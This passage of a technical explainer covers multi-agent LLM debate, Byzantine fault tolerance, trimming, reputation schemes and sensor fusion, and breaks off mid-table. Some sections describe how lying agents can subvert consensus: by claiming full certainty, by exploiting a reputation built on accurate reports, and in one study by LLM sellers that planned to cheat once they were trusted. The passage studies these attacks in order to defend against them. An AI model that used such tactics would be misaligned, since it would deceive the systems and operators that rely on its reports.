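Shi and colleagues also gave language-model agents different views of the same maze and let them discuss the route. The probabilities that the models stated were often no more useful than proposals without probabilities, but recalibrated probabilities consistently improved the result.

### What happens in a debate

Most systems for multi-agent debate follow the same steps:

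1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. The system sends each agent the question again, together with its own answer and its peers' answers and reasons, and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents answer again, and the system repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The system takes a vote on the final answers.

At the station, B would receive A's answer, "closed", with A's reading of the motor log, and C's answer, "open", with C's reasons. B could then keep its own answer, "open", or change it.

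A debate ends with a vote, so comparing it with a single agent doesn't show what the discussion added. Choi, Zhu and Li therefore compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers (*Debate or Vote*, 2025). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on seven benchmarks for two small open models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
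| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

All of the improvement here came from the vote, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, however, voting beat two rounds of debate only because of one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting was still 2.5 percentage points ahead without the arithmetic test.

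Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, every agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it, including itself. On average three answers are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief stays at 60%. The belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It may drift up or down by chance in a single debate, but on average debate doesn't improve it.

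Debate can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. In this example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, because all five agents have updated on the same five answers and now tend to be wrong together.

The proof assumes identical agents that count answers and ignore reasons, so an argument that exposes a mistake has no more effect than a bad argument. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents also respond to reasons.

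### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of trying again. Ten copies of one model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debates, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasons. In one comparison, the agents instead saw reasoning about unrelated problems, and in another, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects from MMLU. The table gives the percentage of votes that were right.

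| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Agents that revised alone did better than debating agents in all six comparisons and used less than half as many tokens. Three of the gaps are ten answers or fewer out of 300 and could be chance, but Ministral's gap on GSM-Hard is far too large for that. In 100 cases, Ministral's agents got the answer right alone but wrong after debating. In 56 of those cases, most of the ten agents had been right before they read one another's answers.

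Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard also produced the worst mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The agents stated an average confidence of 98.1%, but only 14.4% of their individual answers were right. Agents that revised alone stated 97.9% and were right 37.3% of the time, so debate didn't cause the high confidence. But it did make confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Agents revising alone were 5.9 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and after debate the difference was 1.9 points. The difference was smaller after debate in all six comparisons.

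Agents did agree more after debate. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen agents that gave the most common answer rose from 58.4% in the first round to 83.5% after debate, compared with 73.0% when they revised alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents conformed to the majority. That figure, from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, appears to include every agent whose answer matched its peers' most common one. About 87% of those agents already agreed before the debate began, so the figure greatly overstates how many switched to the majority's answer.

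Preliminary tests of other models gave mixed results. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, debate also did worse than revising alone. But Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% alone, a difference of three questions. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50% without it. All these models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents.

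### When the agents differ

Agents in mixed teams have more to teach each other, but weaker agents can also mislead stronger ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. All ten teams voted less accurately after debate on common-sense questions, as did seven on MMLU and four on school maths problems. On MMLU, the accuracy of a team with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while that of a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Overall, agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right.

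Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied where such discussions go wrong. They used a language model to label the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and 500 that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature agreement occurred in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and a mistaken framing of the question persisted in 60% and 8% respectively. Part of this difference is true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it.

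Pitre and colleagues conclude that debate tends to preserve the initial majority, but in their results it helped more often than it hurt. Across six datasets, a wrong initial majority led to a right final answer in 20.7% of debates, while a right one led to a wrong answer in only 3.6%. Debate did more harm than good only on ethical questions. But some of the agents could look up documents during the debate, which may explain much of the gain.

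### Giving better arguments more influence

In the counting model, debate helps if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Suppose again that three of five agents are right, and that they state 90% confidence while the other two state 60%. If the agents add these figures to the counts instead of adding 1 for each answer, the totals become 5.7 and 3.2, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 64%. If the three right agents state 60% and the two wrong ones state 90%, belief in the right answer falls to 56%.

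Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state their confidence more accurately and to use their peers' confidence when revising their answers. They also started debates from more varied answers by drawing ten and keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen, this raised the chance of having at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent.

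| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes made debate better than a vote, but the comparison favours the trained agents because the vote used untrained ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence, which gives a fairer baseline. Starting from varied answers, these models scored 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence training added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

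Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, got larger gains without training the agents. Their system, ConfMAD, pairs two different models that speak in turn, and recalibrates each model's confidence score before the other model sees it. When GPT-4o-mini debated with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, accuracy was 78.3% without confidence scores and 83.3% with them, compared with 82.0% for Llama alone.

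Part of that gain comes from how the system broke ties, since with confidence scores it took the more confident agent's answer instead of choosing at random. But with one of the recalibration methods, both models also ended with more accurate answers of their own in all eight combinations of partner and benchmark, so the scores helped them decide whom to believe. Lin and Hooi didn't include a baseline that skips the discussion and combines the two agents' first answers by recalibrated confidence. Elahi and colleagues found that this simpler method did almost as well as letting agents read each other's reasoning.

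### Finding where the reasoning diverges

An arbiter can also use the agents' reasons without asking any agent to change its answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAuditor that replaces the final vote. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another model reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch, and chooses the better-supported branch.

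In the earlier example, A read the log entry "close" as the valve's state and B read it as a command. Their reasoning diverges there, so the arbiter only has to settle what the entry means. It doesn't have to judge two complete arguments or count the agents on each side.

Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was right 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, it picked the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the complete arguments. On a set of competition problems, the figures were 82% and 73% respectively.

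The method also overturned 2.7% of the majority's right answers on the school problems, so it is worth using there only if there is at least one recoverable mistake for every 24 questions the majority gets right. With a stronger model that already scored about 93% on those problems, the gain shrank to around half a point. Yang and colleagues also note that the method cannot help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. All these tests used questions that a model can largely check by reading, but it cannot check whether a valve has jammed that way.

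### What agents should tell each other

Agents benefit most from messages that contain new information they can check. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several sources. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The table applies the same distinction to messages agent B might receive at the station.

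| Message | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Downstream pressure was 4 bar at 14:05 | A new observation that B can weigh and check |
| C's report rests on the same pressure record as B's | A reason to count B and C as one source |
| The log entry is a command and not a position | A possible error that B can look up |
| A is 90% sure that the valve is closed | One report, which deserves its weight once |
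| Two of the three agents report "open" | Nothing, if B has already seen the reports |

When agents give their sources and times, the result can change even if every agent keeps its answer, because the arbiter can then discount reports that share a source or are out of date. If the observations are too long to send, or in a form the other agents cannot read, recalibrated probabilities are the best substitute.

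Showing agents each other's conclusions or a head count mostly adds pressure to conform. Suppose A learns that B and C disagree with it and changes its report to "open". An arbiter that treats the three matching reports as independent then gives "open" a probability of 98%. But no agent has made a new observation, so the probability based on the original reports is still 38%. If a mistaken start is ten times as bad as a mistaken wait, the arbiter will start the pump against a valve that is probably closed. To prevent this, the arbiter should store every agent's first report before any exchange, and accept a later change only if the agent names the observation or error that led to it.

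## How can agents agree when some are faulty or lying?

The methods so far assume a single arbiter that collects every report. An operator may prefer to do without one because it can break down. Each agent then collects the others' reports and acts on them. A Byzantine agent, one that is faulty or hostile and may send anything, can do more harm in this arrangement because it can send different messages to different peers. If C tells A that the valve is open and tells B that it is closed, A may start the pump while B shuts off the pipe that the pump feeds.

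Such behaviour doesn't require malice. As Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a failing sensor can put a weak signal on a shared wire, and one computer may read that signal as 1 while another reads it as 0.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

A solution to the Byzantine generals problem must give all honest participants the same value, which must be the commander's if the commander is honest. Suppose C is the commander, and A and B tell each other what they heard from C. A hears "open" from C, but B claims that C said "closed".

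If B is the liar, C sent "open" to both A and B, so A must record "open". If C is the liar, it sent "open" to A and "closed" to B, and B truthfully reports what it received. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must record "open" in both. By the same reasoning, B must record "closed" when C sends it "closed". The two honest agents therefore record different values when C is the liar.

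*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that three computers cannot guarantee agreement when one is faulty, however many unsigned messages they exchange. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose nine agents could tolerate three liars. Three computers could then each simulate three of the nine agents, and one faulty computer would control only three of the simulated agents. The three computers would have a way to tolerate one fault, which is impossible. In general, N agents can tolerate B Byzantine ones only if

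N ≥ 3B + 1.

One liar therefore requires four agents, two require seven and three require ten.

Four agents can tolerate one liar by exchanging messages twice. First, each agent sends its own report to the others. Then each passes on what it heard and takes the majority of the three versions it has of each report. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins the station, and C tells A "open" but tells B and D "closed". After the second exchange, A, B and D each have two versions of C's report that say "closed" and one that says "open", so all three record it as "closed".

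| | Heard from C | Relayed by the other two | Recorded for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | closed, closed | closed |
| B | closed | open, closed | closed |
| D | closed | open, closed | closed |

All three honest agents hold the same three versions, so they record the same value. If C is honest and B lies about what C said, A still hears the true version from both C and D.

Tolerating B liars takes B + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. With the basic method, sharing one agent's report takes 9 messages among four agents and 156 among seven. Ordinary software can relay all of these messages, so sharing the report among seven agents doesn't require 156 calls to a language model.

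### What the bound guarantees

When the bound holds, every honest agent can obtain the same list of reports, and the entry for each honest agent is what that agent sent. The entry for a faulty agent may be anything, and the method doesn't have to reveal which agents are faulty. An honest agent's report may still be false.

The agents still need a rule for turning the list into a decision, such as the weighted vote described earlier. If they all apply the same rule to the same list, they reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. This is reasonable for battle plans, but an answer to a factual question can be wrong even when the vote is close. Suppose three honest agents correctly report "open", two honest agents mistakenly report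 "closed", and two liars also report "closed". The agents then accept the false report by four votes to three.

Digital signatures make agreement easier. If C has to sign its reports, and A and B forward the signed originals to each other, both will see C's signature on "open" and on "closed". They then know C is faulty and can ignore it. With unforgeable signatures, honest agents can agree on the list however many agents are lying. A majority vote on that list still needs more honest agents than faulty ones, so if f agents are faulty, there must be at least 2f + 1 in total.

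Software agents can sign messages with little computation, but each message needs a serial number or a time. Otherwise a faulty agent could forward yesterday's signed "open" as if it were new. A signature proves only who signed a report, not that the report is true. If C signs the same false report for everyone, the copies match and the other agents accept it.

### Trimming extreme values

When agents report numbers, they can limit the effect of lies by discarding the extremes. Suppose seven agents report the water level in a reservoir in metres, and up to two of them may be faulty:

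0, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 50

Dropping the two lowest and two highest values leaves 11, 11 and 12, which average 11.3. The average of all seven is 15.1, higher than every report except the 50.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) proved in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that every value that survives such trimming lies within the range of the honest reports. If a false value survives, the rule must have dropped at least two values from the top that were as high or higher. Counting the false value, that makes at least three values, and at most two can come from faulty agents, so the false value can't be higher than the highest honest report. By the same argument, it can't be lower than the lowest honest report.

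The rule also brings honest agents' values closer when liars send them different numbers. Suppose the honest reports are 10, 11, 11, 12 and 12, and both liars send 0 to one honest agent and 50 to another. After trimming, the first agent has 10, 11 and 11, and the second has 11, 12 and 12. Dolev and colleagues' method then takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest remaining values, which gives 10.5 and 11.5. The honest agents' values were up to 2 metres apart and are now at most 1 metre apart. With at least 3B + 1 agents, each further round at least halves the remaining gap.

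This method assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If they can be delayed indefinitely, a slow agent can't be distinguished from one that has stopped, and the method of Dolev and colleagues needs more than five times as many agents as faults. Under those conditions, exact agreement can't be guaranteed if even one agent is faulty. Language-model agents often take an unpredictable time to answer, so the operator has to set a deadline and count any report that misses it as a fault.

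Trimming helps little with yes/no reports. If four agents report "open" and three report "closed", dropping two of each leaves two "open" and one "closed", so the majority stays the same.

Trimming can also discard the most useful report. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others did not. If only the agent that reported 0 saw that the reservoir had just burst, the rule discards the one correct reading. Agents should therefore trim only among reports of the same quantity measured at the same time. Methods that use each sensor's stated margin of error belong with sensor fusion.

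### Can language models agree on a number?

In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues mentioned earlier, language models had to agree on a number without a fixed rule. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

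Even with no traitors present, agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failed games ran out of time, and few ended in agreement on an invalid number. Mentioning that traitors might be present, when none were, reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding traitors to a group of eight honest agents made agreement rarer still, again mostly because games ran out of time.

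*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) added a trimming filter to a similar game. Fifteen honest agents had a fixed number of rounds to agree on a whole number, while traitors tried to pull some of them up and others down. Before each agent saw the proposals, ordinary code removed as many of the highest and lowest as there were traitors. Without the filter, the honest agents agreed less often as the number of traitors grew, but with it they agreed in about 100% of games.

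The experiment was small, using one model with three billion parameters and 30 games for each number of traitors. The traitors were also easy to stop, because they pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. This probably explains why the filter kept working even with too many traitors for the 3B + 1 bound. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

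Part of the improvement came from leaving agents fewer proposals to disagree about. In one set of ten games with no traitors, a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest values left each agent only two or three proposals, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%.

In both studies, traitors had to send the same message to everyone, so neither tested the attack that makes 3B + 1 agents necessary. When all agents receive the same list, a fixed rule such as "take the median" produces agreement immediately, however many are lying. The failures show that these models are poor at inventing an agreement procedure as they go, and the filter helped by carrying out most of the procedure for them. An operator can avoid the problem by using models to produce the reports and ordinary code to run the protocol.

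### When a liar claims to be certain

Some newer protocols give confident agents more influence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed one called CP-WBFT in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The system then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. The confidence score is either a number the agent states or the output of a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the model's internal activity.

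With the probe, a fully connected group of seven agents got every question right although six were "Byzantine". Those six were a slightly weaker model answering as well as it could, not liars, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. The researchers had picked ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one poorly, and the test shows that the probe could recognise the better model on those questions. Stated confidence worked less well. On the ten questions about safe behaviour, the fully connected group got three right, compared with eight in a pilot without confidence weights.

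A liar can exploit this protocol by claiming to be certain. Suppose three honest agents report "closed" with 95%, 90% and 90% confidence, and a liar reports "open" with 100%. Each honest agent sees that the liar is more confident and switches to "open", so the final decision is unanimous and wrong. A majority vote on the original reports would have correctly chosen "closed" by three votes to one.

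In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) let the receiver judge confidence instead. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives, ignoring the senders' scores. The agent discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it rates below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

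The table shows how the accuracy of the strong honest agents changed when every agent could talk to every other. Each group had seven agents, four of them strong and honest. The other three were two weaker honest agents and one liar in the first three tests, and three liars in the last. The liars sent wrong answers and claimed complete certainty. All figures are percentages.

| Test | CP-WBFT | Receiver judges confidence |
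|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 |
| Five common-sense and reading tests | 53 → 38 | 53 → 56 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

Having the receiving agent judge confidence clearly resists this attack better. But on the two hardest tests, the honest agents would have done better without communicating. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents, which ran on GPT-5.6-sol, initially solved every problem correctly. A majority vote on the first answers would therefore have been right every time, with seven model calls per problem instead of the protocol's 91.

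The liars in these tests also made no special effort to persuade. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack. They warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its peers. Their results don't show how well CP-WBFT would resist a liar if the operator ran the probe on each model and the liar couldn't alter the probe's output.

The receiver's judgement is most useful when the receiver can check an answer by reasoning, as in mathematics. Agent A can't tell by reasoning whether the valve is open, as C claims, but it can check whether C has attached a recent, signed sensor record, and give the report little weight if not.

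### When a liar has a good reputation

An agent's track record is harder to fake than its stated confidence, so some protocols weight votes by track record. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents cast votes weighted by reputation. The answer passes if it gets two-thirds of the vote. A series of faulty leaders can delay the decision, and a mediocre answer may pass before anyone sees a better one.

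Jo and Park's own system has no leader. Several agents answer at once, and separate evaluators score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 16, 17 and 18 out of 20 and two liars give it 0, the average falls from 17 to 10.2, but the median falls only to 16. The method needs a majority of honest evaluators, who must also be able to recognise a good answer.

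An agent can earn trust with accurate reports and then use that trust to get a false one accepted. Suppose a new agent has been right in 99 of its 100 checked reports at the station. Its log-odds weight is 4.6, more than the combined 3.9 of A, B and C, so it can outvote all three when it chooses to lie. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every language-model seller in its simulated markets planned to exploit its reputation by cheating near the end, though none had been told to. Those agents stood to profit from cheating, so the result doesn't show that monitoring agents would do the same.

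*DynaTrust* (2026) responds to such agents with a trust score that rises slowly and falls sharply. For example, suppose the score is the share of good reports in an agent's record, and each confirmed lie counts as 50 bad reports. If an agent has 99 good reports and 1 bad one, a single lie lowers its score from 99% to 66%, and the agent then needs 360 more good reports to get back to 90%.

This limits repeated lying but doesn't prevent the first lie. It also doesn't measure accuracy if the system can't tell lies from honest mistakes. Agent A is right in nine of every ten reports, but with a penalty of 50 its score would settle at 9/59, or 15%. Limiting the weight of any single agent protects better against the first lie. For example, the earlier threshold for starting the pump was 2.30, so a limit of 2.20 would prevent any agent from starting it alone.

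Limiting each agent's influence doesn't stop an attacker who controls several agents. *MiniRep* (2026) designs reputation scores for agents that may coordinate their answers, so it also limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same underlying model.

### When the honest agents are wrong together

A group of ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine members. But suppose all ten are honest and follow the protocol, and seven run on the same base model, which misreads the log entry "close" as the valve's position. The protocol gives every agent the same list of seven false reports and three true ones, and a majority vote picks the wrong answer. If the operator counts the seven mistaken agents as faulty, the group would have needed at least 22 members to tolerate them.

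The bound is useful only if the number of faulty agents rarely exceeds B. Suppose each of the ten agents is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, more than three are wrong in about one case in 1,000. If their errors all come from the same defect, all ten are wrong in one case in 20. Adding agents makes failures from independent errors rarer, but it doesn't reduce failures from a shared defect.

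Trimming has the same weakness. Suppose a shared defect makes four of the seven agents report the reservoir's level in feet instead of metres. The reports might be 11, 11, 12, 36, 36, 36 and 39. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest discards two of the three correct readings and leaves 12, 36 and 36.

A shared defect also makes an attack easier, because a text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead every copy that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to take over the agents one by one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that a weakness in a prompt or a bias in training data can make agents of one model family fail identically. It proposes measuring how often agents fail together and using the result to choose which agents vote. It treats agents that share a model family, prompt or document collection as potentially highly correlated until the data justify a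 lower estimate.

An operator can apply the bound to base models by limiting how many agents run on each. If any one model may fail completely, at most three of the ten agents should run on each model, so the group needs at least four models. With signed messages and a majority vote, up to four agents can run on each model, and three models are enough. These limits protect against a defect in only one model, and models from different developers often share errors. They also don't help if all the agents read the same false log entry, so the agents may need an instrument that doesn't depend on the log to settle the valve's state.

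## How are conflicting sensor readings combined?

Trimming gives every gauge the same influence, however precise it is. Sensor fusion, which combines several measurements into one estimate with a stated uncertainty, gives more weight to more precise instruments.

Suppose two gauges measure the water level in the reservoir. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of their errors, meaning the squares of the standard deviations. If an arbiter gives the first reading a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

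w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂.

This is smallest when w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), so each reading's weight should be proportional to 1 divided by its variance. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. With these weights, the variance v of the combined estimate satisfies

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂.

The quantity 1/v is the precision of an estimate. The precisions of independent readings add up, much as the log-odds of independent reports do.

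If the first gauge has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the second 2 metres, their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the first reading gets 80% of the weight. Readings of 10 and 12 metres then combine to 10.4 metres. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.89 metres, slightly lower than the first gauge's.

But suppose the gauges read 10 and 18 metres. The same formula gives 11.6 metres, again with a standard deviation of 0.89, because the formula for the uncertainty doesn't include the readings. The estimate therefore looks as reliable as before, even though the readings clearly conflict. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24 metres, so these two are 3.6 standard deviations apart. If both gauges work and their errors are normally distributed, a gap this large occurs about once in 3,000 pairs of readings. A broken gauge is usually a more likely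 explanation. The best estimate is 11.6 metres only if both gauges work. If one has failed, the best estimate is the reading from the other, either 10 or 18 metres.

### Testing for conflict first

An arbiter should therefore check that readings are compatible before it combines them. For two readings x₁ and x₂, a standard test calculates

(x₁ − x₂)² / (v₁ + v₂).

If both gauges work, this quantity exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of cases. Here it is 12.8, so the arbiter should not combine the readings. Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which can also be calculated for several measured quantities at once. Graf (2026) points out in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that metres, pixels and angles are not directly comparable. Dividing by the expected noise solves this, so a program can use the same test on a camera and a laser scanner.

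At a 1% false-alarm rate, an arbiter that checks two working gauges every second raises 864 false alarms a day. It can wait for several failed tests in a row before it reacts, but then it reacts later to real faults. The test also often misses small faults. If the second gauge drifts by 3 metres, a single test detects the drift only about 11% of the time.

The test also doesn't show which gauge is wrong. Suppose a third gauge, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, reads 11. It is compatible with the reading of 10 but lies 3.1 standard deviations from 18, so the arbiter can drop the 18 and average the other two to get 10.5. This is a majority vote among gauges, and it fails if the two that agree share a fault.

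### Readings over time

The Kalman filter applies inverse-variance weighting to a quantity that changes. It first predicts the new value from the old estimate and increases the variance to allow for unpredictable changes. It then combines the prediction with the next reading as if the prediction were a reading from another sensor.

Suppose the filter estimates the water level at 10 metres, with a variance of 1. Over the next hour the pump should raise the level by 0.5 metres, and unmeasured inflow adds 1 to the variance. The prediction is then 10.5 metres with a variance of 2. If a gauge with a variance of 2 reads 12 metres, the prediction and the reading get equal weight. The new estimate is 11.25 metres, with a variance of 1.

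The filter can also use its prediction to test a single gauge. In this example the gap between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so a reading of 18 would be 3.75 standard deviations above the prediction, and the filter could reject it. But a filter that underestimates the uncertainty in its predictions may reject correct readings.

Julier and Uhlmann (1997), in *A New Extension of the Kalman Filter to Nonlinear Systems*, describe the Kalman filter as one of the most widely used methods of tracking and estimation, partly because it is simple and robust. It is harder to apply when the system's equations aren't linear. The most common solution is to replace them with straight-line approximations around the current estimate.

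### Counting the same reading twice

Inverse-variance weighting assumes independent errors, and Graf notes that this assumption routinely fails in groups of machines. One reason is that machines pass on one another's estimates. Suppose two robots measure the position of a doorway along a corridor, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The first gets 10 metres and the second gets 12. They then take turns sending each other their latest estimate, and each treats every message as new, independent evidence.

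| Messages so far | Receiver's new estimate | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 10.67 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 10.76 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The first message is useful because it gives the second robot a reading it didn't have. In the second message, the first robot gets its own reading back as part of the average and counts it again. After six messages, the first robot's stated uncertainty is less than a third of the true figure, although neither robot has looked at the doorway again. If the first robot now took a fresh reading, it would give that reading a weight of less than 5%, when the correct weight is about a third.

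Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchanged their estimates. When the car and truck treated these estimates as independent, tracking was fairly good at first, but the car's estimate gradually became overconfident. New measurements then had too little influence, so the estimate overshot when the van turned. This was a single example, though Forsling and colleagues consider it typical.

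Robots could avoid some double counting by exchanging raw readings with identifiers, so that each robot uses every reading once. However, Forsling and colleagues expect that tracking which sensor supplied what will become impossible in a large network of vehicles. Errors can also be correlated when no data is exchanged. If two trackers both assume that the van will go straight and it turns, both predictions will have the same error. Sensors that interfere with each other can also have correlated noise.

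If the covariance c between two errors is known, the best weight for the first reading is

(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

If two readings have error variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1, the weighted average with the lowest variance gives the less precise reading no weight. If their errors were uncorrelated, that reading would get 20% of the weight.

### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a cautious method for cases where nobody knows how far the errors overlap. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed it in 1997. It chooses a number ω between 0 and 1, divides the first estimate's variance by ω and the second's by 1 − ω, and combines the results as if they were independent:

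1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂.

With ω = ½, for example, this doubles both variances, which is enough to cover every possible correlation. The combined error is the sum of two weighted errors, a and b, and (a + b)² can't exceed 2a² + 2b², because the difference is (a − b)², which is never negative. Other values of ω work for similar reasons, so the program can choose the one that gives the smallest stated uncertainty.

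For a single quantity, this choice keeps the estimate with the smaller variance and ignores the other. With variances of 1 and 4, the smallest combined variance is 1, at ω = 1. In the doorway example, the stated standard deviation would stay at 1 metre however many messages the robots exchanged. That is too high, but it would not cause a robot to ignore new readings.

Covariance intersection is more useful when sources are accurate about different things. Suppose one robot estimates an object's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre east–west and 3 metres north–south, and another robot's figures are reversed. Covariance intersection gives a combined estimate with a standard deviation of 1.34 metres in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, the estimates could be combined to give 0.95 metres.

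*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic, because it treats all data as fully correlated and can't benefit from independent information. The method needs this pessimism to guarantee a bound that holds for every correlation. According to Forsling and colleagues, no tighter bound is possible when the correlation is completely unknown. If an operator can measure the overlap, as Elahi and colleagues did for pairs of language models, the combined estimate can be less pessimistic. Their discount for overlap usually let the second agent add some evidence, whereas covariance intersection counts two equally precise estimates of the same quantity as one.

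The guarantee also requires each source's stated uncertainty to be correct. For the conflicting readings of 10 and 18 metres, covariance intersection returns 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1. If the first gauge is broken, that estimate is worse than 11.6 metres. The arbiter therefore still has to test for conflict before combining the readings.

### Ranges instead of averages

Another approach assumes only that a working gauge gives a range containing the true value, and that at most a certain number of gauges are faulty. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) developed this approach for programs that control industrial processes. Suppose four gauges give the following ranges for the water level, and at most one gauge is faulty.

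| Gauge | Range in metres |
|---|---|
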